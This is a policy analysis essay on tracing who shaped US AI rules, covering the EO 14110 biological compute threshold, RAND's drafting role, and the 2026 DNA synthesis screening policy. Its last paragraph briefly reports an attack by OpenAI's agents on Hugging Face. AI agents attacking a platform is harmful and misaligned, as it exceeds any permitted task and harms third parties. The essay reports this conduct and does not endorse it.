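*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Washington, examines the evidence people cite when they comment on AI policy. The researchers searched the Federal Register for AI terms and selected 40 dockets, which are agency files on particular proposals or requests for information. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The researchers collected 13,698 comments, using freedom-of-information requests for 146 that agencies had not made public. After they removed very short comments, form letters and files without usable text, 2,664 remained.

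The Action Plan's comments are probably in this collection. The researchers downloaded some comments from the federal office that handled the plan's request for information, and their example of a form letter is a complaint about OpenAI and Google's demands on copyright. If the plan's comments are included, they make up most of the original 13,698. But the paper does not list the 40 dockets, so readers can't check which ones concern biology. One of its statistical tables also counts only 26 dockets.

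Tran and colleagues used a language model to find the citations and sorted them into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They then compared types of commenter, holding comment length constant. Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that ranges from news stories to companies' own technical reports. A comment twice as long had about 2.4 times as many citations.

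More than half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once. Of these commenters, 38 made 55% of all self-citations, and they included universities, civil society groups, companies and trade associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that the risk of a few voices dominating the evidence comes more from particular organisations than from industry as a whole.

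They also find little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. That seems right for citations, but companies can also explain things in meetings or share unpublished test results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did by letting the AI Safety Institute test their models. The researchers also left out every attachment after the first, and a company might put a technical report in a later one.

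The researchers' description of civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the choices open to officials, is harder to accept. It rests largely on these groups citing many sources of every kind, but an advocate can do the same with sources that all support one side. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used their citations and don't know what effect the citations had on regulators.

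The two biosecurity comments show why that last limit matters. The center's comment has 70 numbered footnotes, several citing its own work, while the version of NTI's comment on NTI's website has none. Yet NTI did just as well in the scoring above. Two comments can't establish a pattern, but in this case the number of sources a group supplied was a poor guide to what officials took from it.

### The people who wrote the plan

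Dean Ball, a policy analyst, was the plan's primary staff drafter, according to *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, The Cognitive Revolution's summary of a podcast interview from about a year after the plan came out. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that he joined OSTP in mid-April 2025, a month after comments closed, and announced his departure on 11 August. He told Lawfare that OSTP had recruited him for a job that would "heavily involve leading the drafting of the action plan".

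Dated outlines could help test the rival explanations, because Ball arrived about three weeks before Trump signed the May order. If an outline from April already included screening, the published order can't have been the reason, although Ball or a colleague might have known it was coming. If screening first appeared after 5 May, the order becomes an even more likely reason. Ball could also have favoured screening before he took the job, in which case the comments may only have confirmed his view.

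Ball could also draw on outside advice beyond the public comments. An announcement on Luma, an events website, for a talk with him mentions both "some 10,000 stakeholder comments" and research conversations with people at frontier AI labs. The announcement is promotional and gives no details of what they discussed. But it suggests that AI companies could reach the drafter without leaving a record in the comment file, and biosecurity specialists may have reached him that way too.

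Ball later moved to OpenAI, which gives him a reason to be careful when he talks about AI companies' part in the plan, so a researcher should check his recollections against documents from 2025. The move is not evidence that OpenAI influenced the plan.

Ball may not have decided what went into the biosecurity section. He told Statecraft, an interview series about how government works, that OSTP "has no formal power" and tends to be "like the little brother" to the National Security Council, especially on technology. Council officials could have insisted on screening, or on the sentence about evaluations, regardless of what Ball had read in the comments.

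## Executive Order 14110: what interviews and leaks can establish

Researchers studying the Action Plan can read the public comments, but Executive Order 14110 has no comment file. The White House also published no draft before President Biden signed the order, since revoked, on 30 October 2023. Researchers therefore have to rely on what people who saw the drafting tell them or journalists.

The computing threshold for biological AI models in the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is a good test of what interviews and leaks can establish, because someone must have chosen the number. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies on their most powerful AI models, including how they protected a model from theft and whether tests showed that it could help someone make a biological weapon. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied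 to any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. For a model trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason for either number.

### Clues in the number

Without a lower threshold for biological models, the reporting rule would have missed them. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* surveys nearly a hundred such models. One of them, the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap Research, took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train, which is six times the biological threshold but about 1/170 of the general one. More than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the biological threshold, and the computing power used to train such models was growing eight- to tenfold a year.

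Anyone who had read the main papers on protein models could therefore have arrived at 10^23 as a round number near the frontier. The separate biological threshold is stronger evidence about its author, who must have known that biological models are much smaller than chatbots. That still leaves many candidates, including White House staff, government laboratories, AI companies, think tanks and the academic scientists who train biological models.

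The rule covered models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, which left a gap. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included protein and gene databases. It probably fell outside the rule because most of its training data was something else. A developer could also train a general model with 10^25 operations, include every known protein sequence, and still not have to report it. A biologist who builds these models might have spotted the problem, but so might a lawyer, and the drafters may have accepted it to keep the rule simple.

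The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model covers only large, broadly trained models. A model trained mainly on protein sequences doesn't fit that definition well, yet the biological threshold covers it. Someone may have added the threshold after colleagues had settled the definition, or different people may have written the two passages. One person drafting in a hurry would also explain the mismatch, so it is only weak evidence.

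An early blog post by CSET, a technology policy think tank at Georgetown University, points out that the threshold gives biological systems more oversight than general ones, but does not say who wanted this difference.

### RAND's part in the order

Most published accounts of the order's drafting concern RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that runs four research centres for the US government. Politico reported on its role in December 2023. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter in which Senator Ted Cruz, then its senior Republican, used that reporting to demand an explanation from RAND's president, Jason Matheny. The table sets out the letter's main claims.

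| Claim in the letter | Who is behind it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| RAND helped the White House draft the order | Matheny, through Politico | RAND took part |
| RAND gave initial recommendations for some provisions | A RAND spokesperson, through Politico | RAND took part, in a smaller way |
| RAND's "senior information scientist" and others supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4 | Politico, with no source named in the letter | RAND worked on the part of the order that contains the threshold |
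| The order includes all six recommendations that a RAND official made to Congress | Cruz's own comparison | The order agreed with RAND |

Matheny's statement is good evidence that RAND took part, because he was describing the work of his own staff. He had some reason to play up RAND's role, though, since a part in a presidential order can impress colleagues and funders. The spokesperson had a reason to play it down once it became controversial. Both could be describing the same work, because "recommendations" may arrive as draft paragraphs. Cruz opposed the order and accused the administration of using AI rules to censor speech, which gave him a reason to make RAND's role look large. His letter includes no account from the White House.

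Leaks tend to reveal who was involved more often than who wrote which clause, because leakers choose what to pass on and journalists choose what to print. Politico's headline was about a think tank with ties to technology billionaires, a more newsworthy subject than a numerical threshold in subsection 4.2. Readers also can't tell whether an unnamed source is a proud participant or a resentful one.

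Cruz's comparison is easier to check, because RAND published the testimony. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Jeff Alstott (2023) proposed six actions to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. He was then a senior information scientist at RAND, so he is probably the person Politico meant. He had worked on technology policy at OSTP and the National Security Council.

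The order covers most of Alstott's subjects but usually requires less. Under both his proposal and the order, operators would report large computing clusters to the government. But he wanted developers to maintain responsible security procedures, while the order made them report whatever protections they had. He wanted independent assessors to judge whether a model threatened national security, with the option of holding back its release, whereas the order required companies to report the results of their own tests. The reporting rules omit his safe harbour, which would have let companies share safety problems. He wanted DNA suppliers to screen customers and check sequences above a set length, such as 50 base pairs. The order set no length and used research funding to steer buyers to suppliers that screened.

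The match on 10^26 is closer. Alstott suggested that figure for his security requirement and said a system of that size would be several times larger than any made before. He may have introduced the figure to the White House or heard it from former colleagues there.

Alstott's testimony does not propose a lower threshold for biological models. The proposal would have fitted well there, since he devoted a paragraph to biological attacks and two of his six recommendations to DNA synthesis. Its absence is only slight evidence against RAND as the source, because the testimony was short and he could have had the idea in October or raised it privately.

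His reasoning about 10^26 also doesn't lead to 10^23. A biological threshold several times the training compute of any earlier model would have been above 10^24, because xTrimoPGLM-100B finished training in June 2023. Whoever chose 10^23 may have worked from an older list of models, ignored Chinese ones, or wanted to cover models that already existed. An interviewee who could explain which of these happened would probably know how the choice was made.

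### From taking part to supplying a number

The evidence that RAND took part is strong, but to connect RAND to the threshold, a researcher would also have to show that its drafts covered the reporting rules and that the biological figure started with RAND. Section 4 is long and also covers subjects such as critical infrastructure and the labelling of AI-generated images, so RAND's staff could have written much of it without touching the threshold. Even if they did write the threshold sentence, an official may have given them the number.

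Uncertainty compounds at each step of the argument that RAND supplied the biological figure, as some illustrative guesses show. Suppose there is a 95% chance that RAND contributed to the order. If it did, suppose there is a 50% chance that its drafts covered the reporting rules, and if they did, a 40% chance that the figure was RAND's own idea. The chance that RAND supplied the figure is then 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 19%. Removing all doubt that RAND contributed would raise this only to 20%, while proof that its drafts covered the reporting rules would raise it to 40%.

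Later reporting has mostly added detail about personal ties. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses government records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny, who held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan told the newspaper that he followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

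These records are firmer evidence than an unnamed source, but they concern a hiring decision. Matheny had left the White House sixteen months before Biden signed the order, and the article doesn't mention the threshold. The ties also make it harder to judge what officials would have written without RAND. RAND's leaders and White House officials had worked together and may have thought alike, in which case officials might have set a lower threshold for biology anyway. The newspaper acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

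### Interviewing people who saw the drafting

An elite interview is a research interview with someone who took part in a decision or watched it closely. For this clause, the interviewer wants the few people who held the draft, those who had to approve it, and those who argued for something else and lost. The last group is especially useful because its members remember the alternatives and have little reason to make the process look orderly. A representative sample of biosecurity experts, as in an opinion survey, would consist mostly of people who know nothing about how the clause came about.

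Interviewers can find a partial list of offices to approach in the order itself. The Commerce Secretary must consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence when revising the criteria, so people in those offices may also have reviewed the original numbers. In his letter, Cruz asked RAND to name everyone there who had worked on the order and, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), to provide a list of meetings. A full answer would have given an interviewer names and dates.

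Interviewers usually ask each person to suggest others. If they start only at RAND, they will mostly hear from people RAND staff know, so they should start in several places, including the AI companies and the university laboratories that train protein models. They should also record who refuses. If everyone from one office declines, the remaining accounts will be skewed towards the other offices.

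Interviewers should ask about drafts and rejected options first, and about influence last, once the interviewee has committed to a sequence of events, because the order of the questions affects the answers. People who are asked "Did RAND influence the threshold?" may defend a friend or settle a score, and they learn which theory the interviewer has in mind. It is better to start with a question like "What number was in the first version you saw?", since someone else may be able to confirm the answer.

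People are more willing to talk anonymously, particularly if they still work in government or may want to return. But readers then can't judge the speaker's motives. A researcher can partly make up for this by describing the person's position ("an official who reviewed section 4") and saying whether the account is first-hand. Two people who heard the story from the same third person, or read it in Politico, should count as one source.

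Memory is a serious problem three years after the event. The final figure of 10^23 is now well known, so an interviewee may sincerely remember it as the one people had in mind from the start. Calendars, old emails and a printed copy of the order help people remember. Interviewees are more reliable about sequences ("it changed after the meeting with Energy") than about dates.

Sources' motives have also changed. In October 2023, having contributed to the order was something to boast about. After Cruz's letter, anyone at RAND had a reason to play down their role, and former officials have a lasting reason to say that the White House made its own decisions. A statement deserves extra weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, for example if a RAND researcher said the number came from a company, or an official admitted pasting in a figure without checking it.

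Interviews are most useful when they lead to documents, such as a dated draft or a covering email. White House records are hard to obtain, but a think tank, company or university may have kept its own copy of what it sent. An interviewer should always ask whether the person still has anything in writing.

### Asking who mattered

In the reputational method, a researcher asks a group of insiders which organisations had the most influence, then ranks the organisations by how often insiders name them. The method takes little effort and can detect influence through private channels that leave no public record. However, it measures reputation rather than influence, and people tend to name organisations they have seen at meetings or read about.

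Suppose a researcher asks 20 people who worked on AI policy in 2023 to name the main influences on the order. Fourteen name RAND, nine name OpenAI, and one names a scientist at a government laboratory. The scientist may have told a drafter in one phone call that a threshold of 10^23 was about right. RAND would still rank first, partly because of Politico's article. The question also covers the whole order, so even perfectly informed answers wouldn't show who influenced one clause.

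*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the best-known interview study of influence on US AI policy, is a useful comparison. It reports 17 interviews on how AI companies try to shape policy. The researchers chose interviews because most information about industry influence isn't public. The first author held them online in January and February 2024, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were anonymous. They included a current congressional staffer and a former one, and the others came from universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe. The researchers contacted nobody who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI.

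Each interviewee saw a table of ways companies can influence policy and said which ones mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers then independently sorted the transcripts into categories. Interviewees cited agenda-setting, in which companies steer the problems and solutions that officials discuss, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They cited direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence through academics in 10, and companies' control over information in nine. Most interviewees worried about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition. Most also did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

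The study is reasonable evidence of what informed outsiders thought in early 2024. It is weaker evidence of how common each kind of influence was, because the table may have prompted people to mention examples they would otherwise have left out. Some examples may also have come from the news. Two interviewees separately mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who lobbied over the EU's AI law for Mistral, a company he had co-founded, and Wei and colleagues cite a press report on the same case.

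None of the 17 experts interviewed was described as a White House official, and the questions were about companies in general rather than any particular provision. An expert may be right that companies set the agenda in Washington without knowing who chose the 10^23 threshold. Companies could have used their influence against the clause, to draw officials' attention away from biology, or in its favour, to draw attention to other developers' models. The general finding is consistent with both possibilities, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

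The study would also have had trouble classifying RAND, because its framework treats academics and think tanks as intermediaries through which companies may act, while the question about the order is whether a think tank had an effect of its own. The first author was a fellow at RAND, and RAND's ethics committee approved the study. These ties don't discredit a project about companies, but an interviewer with the same connection would have trouble getting frank answers about RAND's part in the order.

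Researchers can also use news coverage to study influence across many cases, but it has a similar bias. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of corporate influence in news articles around large AI events in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. This approach doesn't depend on interviewees' memories, but it can find only what journalists noticed and thought worth reporting.

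### Questions that would settle the threshold's origin

An interviewer who reached the right people would need answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

1. When did a separate threshold for biological models first appear in a draft, and what was the number?
2. Who was editing the draft at that point, and who had sent them text or advice on the reporting rules?
3. Which came first, the idea of a lower threshold or the figure of 10^23?
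4. What alternatives did people discuss, such as 10^22, 10^24, a list of dangerous capabilities, or no biological rule at all, and who argued for each?
5. How did anyone arrive at 10^23? Was there a list of existing models, and was xTrimoPGLM-100B on it?
6. Who wrote "primarily", and did anyone raise the problem of models trained on mixed data?
7. What did RAND's written drafts say about biological models, on what dates, and had an official asked for that passage?
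8. Which companies, scientists or biosecurity specialists saw the figure before 30 October 2023, and did any of them object?
9. Would the order have had a lower threshold for biology if RAND had sent nothing?

Answers to the first two questions could rule out RAND as the source of the number. If a draft contained 10^23 before RAND sent the White House anything on the subject, RAND fails the hoop test, although it might still have defended the figure later. If the number first appears in RAND's text, the seventh question matters most, because an official who had asked for a threshold at that level would deserve much of the credit.

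The fourth and fifth questions help check both the history and whether the interviewee was involved in it. Someone who was should remember at least one rejected option and be able to explain roughly how the arithmetic was done. A confident account that mentions no alternatives may be a reconstruction from the published text.

The ninth question asks for an opinion, even from the person who typed the number. An official can truthfully say that RAND's draft was the source and also believe that a colleague would have proposed something similar a week later. Answers to the eighth question would help judge that belief, because if several groups had independently asked for a lower threshold, the order would probably have had one without RAND, perhaps at a different number.

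## The 2026 US DNA synthesis screening policy: testing rival causes in order

Executive Order 14110 also made DNA screening a condition of federal research money, and that provision is much easier to trace than the computing threshold. The provision's latest successor is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), which the White House released on 5 November 2026. By then AI companies, DNA suppliers, scientists and biosecurity groups had all asked for mandatory screening. Researchers can put these requests and the government's texts on one timeline and test the possible causes in date order.

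The fullest account of the policy is the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, written by two of its staff a week later. Anyone who receives federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with a screening system that NIST has verified. It must also check who its customers are, report any flagged order, and keep its records for at least eight years. The government can cut off a violator's funding immediately and refuse it new funding for up to five years.

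NTI is campaigning for a stricter law, which gives it a reason to stress the policy's limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), written for Congress by nonpartisan staff, describes the same central requirement and the same role for NIST. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises *Science* magazine's report for Chinese readers and gives a phase-in period of 340 days, which agrees with NTI's date of October 2027 for the policy to take full effect.

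### The timeline

Screening is older than the current debate about AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA. It describes American screening practice as a series of reactions by government and private groups. After the poliovirus work, private groups developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily. The US health department (HHS) drafted guidance in 2009, received 22 responses and published the *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). Almost everyone who lobbied on NSTM-6 could therefore draw on the same older documents.

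HHS replaced that text with its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). Seventeen days later, Executive Order 14110 directed agencies to make screening a condition of funding. OSTP published the detailed framework on 29 April 2024, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*. Suppliers only had to attest that they complied, either on a public website or in a statement to the customer and the funding agency, as the center explains in *Providers* (2025).

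President Trump's Executive Order 14292 then required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness. NTI notes that NSTM-6 came 15 months after the order's deadline, so the deadline fell in early August 2025.

Outside groups kept lobbying in the meantime. Scott Weathers of ARI sent OSTP detailed recommendations in July 2025. In June 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published a strategy called *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*. The institute also organised an open letter to Congress with the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI).

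| Date | Text | What it contained on screening |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2023 | HHS guidance | Voluntary advice to suppliers, benchtop manufacturers and customers |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Screening as a funding condition |
| 29 April 2024 | OSTP framework | Detailed rules, with suppliers attesting to their own compliance |
| 5 May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | A replacement framework, with penalties |
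| 9 July 2025 | ARI recommendations | Independent tests, a faster timetable, benchtop controls |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Enforcement in place of voluntary attestation |
| Before June 2026 | Senate bill S. 3741 | Screening by all suppliers to US customers |
| 3–4 June 2026 | Open letter and Institute for Progress strategy | Mandatory screening and record keeping |
| 31 August 2026 | House bill H.R. 10197 | Security of DNA and RNA synthesis in commerce |
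| 5 November 2026 | NSTM-6 | Certified suppliers for federal life sciences grantees |

### Requests that came too late

A hoop test on dates rules out some claims immediately. For example, ARI can't use its July 2025 recommendations to claim credit for the penalties in Executive Order 14292, because Trump had signed the order 65 days earlier. In the recommendations, Weathers applauds the order's funding requirement and supports its penalties. ARI might have lobbied for penalties before May, but it would need an earlier document to show that.

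The open letter also came too late to explain S. 3741. The Institute for Progress had already described the Senate bill in the strategy it published on 4 June, and the letter's signatories applauded "the legislative efforts currently underway". The letter did come before H.R. 10197, which PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists as introduced on 31 August, so it may have encouraged the House sponsors.

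Scientists who use AI to design proteins have also made voluntary commitments on DNA screening, usually dated to March 2024. If that date is right, the commitments came more than four months after Executive Order 14110 and can't have inspired its funding condition. The order may instead have encouraged the scientists to promise what their funders were about to require. The commitments could still have affected the details of the April 2024 framework, though OSTP would have had only weeks to use them.

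### Why the June letter can't identify a cause

The letter, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), asked Congress to make screening mandatory for DNA orders and for the machines that make DNA. Its signatories are unusually varied. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as David Baker, a protein designer who won a Nobel Prize. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed.

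That agreement probably helped the campaign, but it makes tracing who influenced the result much harder. Whether the AI companies, the DNA suppliers or the academics persuaded the White House, the policy would almost certainly have required screening. The likelihood ratio between any two of these explanations is therefore about 1, so the policy's existence can't help a researcher choose between them. Social scientists call this an identification problem, and collecting more signatures would make it worse.

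The signatories' interests differ more than their requests do. The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy puts the work on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on AI developers. AI companies could therefore support a safeguard that others would mostly pay for. DNA suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to want a rule requiring it. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and that providers who skip it "may win the order".

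Gammack's motive has raised some concern about regulatory capture. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists capture among the policy's risks. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, argue that uniform standards would prevent it, and they cite a British estimate of £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. The Institute for Progress cites a study in which AI-assisted customer checks cost $1.18 each, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer. If that holds up in practice, a screening rule gives large companies less of an advantage over small ones. But a group can gain from a policy it did nothing to bring about, so these arguments don't show who influenced the text.

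Some of the campaigners were also connected. Joshua Monrad co-wrote the Institute for Progress strategy. He co-founded Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, and advises the OpenAI Foundation, according to the Institute for Progress' *Joshua Monrad* page. A researcher who counted the strategy, the letter, the funder and OpenAI as four independent requests would probably be counting some of the same effort twice.

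### Where the requests and the policy differ

The letter's signatories wanted a law covering every supplier, while NSTM-6 covers federal grantees. This difference is weaker evidence that the letter didn't cause the policy than it seems, because the president can't pass a law. Weathers had told OSTP that agencies needed clearer authority from Congress because much commercial DNA synthesis falls outside federal funding. Even officials who fully agreed with the letter might have written a policy only for grantees.

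Suppose there is an 85% chance that officials would have limited the policy to grantees if the letter had persuaded them, and a 98% chance if they were only carrying out the May 2025 order. Both numbers are guesses. The likelihood ratio is about 0.87, so a researcher who was 25% confident that the letter influenced the policy would become about 22% confident.

Choices that officials were free to make are more informative. Weathers wanted the condition to cover all federally funded work that uses synthetic DNA, including farming and industrial biotechnology. The AI Action Plan had also used the broad phrase "scientific research". NSTM-6 returned to life sciences, the scope that Weathers attributes to section 4(b) of the May order. Weathers also wanted a full review every two years, but the policy calls for one at least every four. The drafters did not follow ARI in either case, which suggests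 that they were working mainly from the order.

The policy's preamble contains better evidence of the DNA suppliers' influence. NTI reports that the preamble describes responsible firms having to compete against firms that skip safeguards, which is Gammack's complaint. Weathers and the Institute for Progress had made the same argument, so the drafters could have got it from a think tank. But the argument concerns the suppliers' business, and the suppliers probably made it first. They may have contributed part of the policy's justification but none of its requirements.

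The letter's main request is still before Congress. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsor the Senate bill. It would require every provider selling to US customers to screen, with audits and adversarial testing, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. It would also cover resellers and makers of benchtop machines, according to a machine-written summary, Congress Docket's *119 S 3741*. The House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. NTI wants sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. If they do, researchers will have dated versions to compare, as they did with SB 1047.

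### Certified suppliers

One part of this provision, the requirement to buy from suppliers that follow government rules, dates from October 2023, so no request made in 2025 or 2026 could have caused it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found documents from the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department confirming that agencies had applied the requirement.

Independent testing is newer. Suppliers attested to their own compliance under the 2024 framework, while NIST will verify screening systems under NSTM-6 and run mock attacks on both the systems and the suppliers. ARI asked for this kind of scrutiny, including test orders and audits, in July 2025 and suggested that NIST organise it. The AI Action Plan rejected voluntary attestation two weeks later. That was probably too soon for ARI's recommendations to have changed the plan, and both may have been responses to the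 May order's demand for enforcement.

ARI's design also differs from the final policy. Weathers wanted accredited private firms to compete to inspect suppliers, while NTI describes NIST doing the testing itself. NIST already had a programme with outside partners on screening standards, so it didn't need ARI to introduce it to the subject. ARI's request for dedicated NIST funding doesn't seem to have succeeded. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy told *Science* that it was uncertain whether the money would come.

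The Institute for Progress is an unlikely source for this provision, although it wanted independent audits. It argued against publicly listing suppliers that screen because a list would also reveal which ones did not, but a certification scheme has to give grantees some way to find out who qualifies. The scheme's designers either disagreed with the institute or had settled on certification before the institute published its strategy.

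### The 50-nucleotide threshold

HHS's October 2023 guidance already recommended a 50-nucleotide screening window, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. The 2024 framework scheduled the change from 200 nucleotides to 50 for October 2026. Weathers knew this and asked OSTP to bring the date forward to 13 October 2025.

The policy's figure of 50 matches ARI's request, but it was already government policy before ARI wrote, so comparing numbers alone would overstate ARI's influence. The new part of ARI's request was an earlier date, which the government refused. NSTM-6 will not take full effect until October 2027, two years after the date ARI proposed and a year after the government's previous date.

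RAND's Jeff Alstott suggested a threshold of 50 base pairs in his Senate testimony only 24 days before HHS published its guidance. HHS had probably settled a technical detail like this by then. He might have raised the idea earlier, when he worked in the White House, or learned of HHS's plans there. The threshold therefore originated in the drafting of the 2023 guidance, well before the campaigns of 2025 and 2026.

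Some specialists now want a lower threshold. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but criticised its threshold. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that Sentinel Bio is working on policies and tools to screen ever shorter fragments. Officials following the newest specialist advice might have gone below 50, so keeping the old figure is mild evidence that they took it from the earlier government texts. However, they may have heard the new advice and decided it would cost too much.

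### Control of benchtop synthesisers

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA instead of ordering it from a supplier. The 2024 framework already covered their sale. Manufacturers had to check that buyers were legitimate and track machines that changed hands, according to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

NSTM-6 also requires the machine itself to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. NTI mentions an exception for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The 2023 HHS guidance had already recommended that manufacturers identify dangerous sequences before a machine makes them, but it was voluntary and left manufacturers to work out how.

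ARI is the best-documented outside candidate for the source of the new part. Weathers asked for machines that send logs of their work to a monitoring system, and he suggested built-in hardware that would block a minimum set of sequences. Sending logs afterward is different from requiring permission beforehand. The hardware is closer to the final rule, but Weathers said only that the framework "may include" it.

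Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins complained to *Science* that the policy applies only to new machines. It encourages, but doesn't require, manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old ones. Weathers had also concentrated on controls added during manufacture. This similarity is weak evidence of influence, since a rule for new machines is much easier to write than one for machines that laboratories already own.

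The Institute for Progress and Sentinel Bio both say that nobody works full time on securing benchtop machines. If so, only a few people outside government could have proposed the authorisation rule, and an interviewer could approach most of them. The manufacturers should be among the first approached, because they would know whether the design was feasible and would have had strong views about it.

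### Record keeping for eight years

The letter's signatories emphasized record keeping, even in the title. They wanted providers to record orders and sequence data so that investigators could trace a threat back to its source. But the 2023 HHS guidance had already recommended that everyone involved keep records of transfers of "sequences of concern", meaning those linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.

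The letter went further than the guidance by including sequences that would not raise concern on their own, which gives researchers a good way to tell the two sources apart. NSTM-6 is closer to the letter if it requires records of every order, and closer to the guidance if it requires records only of flagged orders or of transfers of dangerous sequences. NTI's summary states how long records must be kept but not which orders the rule covers.

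Neither the letter nor ARI's recommendations proposed eight years. The figure is probably older than both, and the first place to look for it is the 2010 HHS guidance. Eight years is also the time limit in US law for prosecuting many terrorism offences, so a government lawyer had a reason to choose it without outside advice. The letter could still have helped turn a recommendation into a requirement. To show that, its organisers would need a draft dated before June 2026 that lacks the requirement.

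### Penalties tied to federal funding

The penalties come from Executive Order 14292. Two months after Trump signed it, Weathers described enforcement provisions that hold whole organisations responsible for violations by their grant recipients and employees. NTI describes the same unusual feature in NSTM-6, under which one researcher's violation can count against the entire institution.

By crediting the order with the penalties, Weathers gave up a chance to claim them for ARI, though he had a reason to flatter the administration and his recommendations are full of praise for it. Hopkins's guide to the AI Action Plan also attributes enforcement to the order. The five-year limit and the link to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, probably come from the order too, since the White House issued NSTM-6 under it.

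ARI asked OSTP to keep the rule covering whole institutions. Universities had an obvious reason to want it weakened, so ARI may have helped to protect it. Showing that would require evidence that officials had considered dropping the rule. The larger question is who influenced the order itself, which Trump signed without a public draft.

### Claims of credit and the date of release

In a post the day after the policy came out, Monrad and colleagues called it one of two "major milestones for our effort to secure the DNA supply chain". The other was hiring Tessa Alexanian, the post's third author. A funder has good reasons to associate itself with a success, and the post ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Monrad and colleagues don't claim credit for any particular provision, and they thank "champions inside and outside of government who made it happen".

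The thanks are more useful to a researcher than the claim because they suggest that Sentinel's staff know which officials pushed for the policy. The post also describes Alexanian as a key adviser to "numerous major policy efforts" on DNA screening. It does not specify whether NSTM-6 was one of them, so an interviewer should ask her what she sent, to whom and when.

Hopkins gives a more modest account in her 2026 article, published online three months before the policy. She attributes the momentum behind screening to bipartisan security concerns, industry support and biosecurity incidents. Her own center had lobbied for screening, so her account is more credible for crediting several converging causes. However, she explains only the political momentum, not where any clause came from.

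Outside pressure may have affected the release date more than the contents. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, published in September 2026, argues that biosecurity had largely dropped off the administration's agenda until incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, revived concern. The June letter came between the missed deadline and the release, so it could also have helped prompt it.

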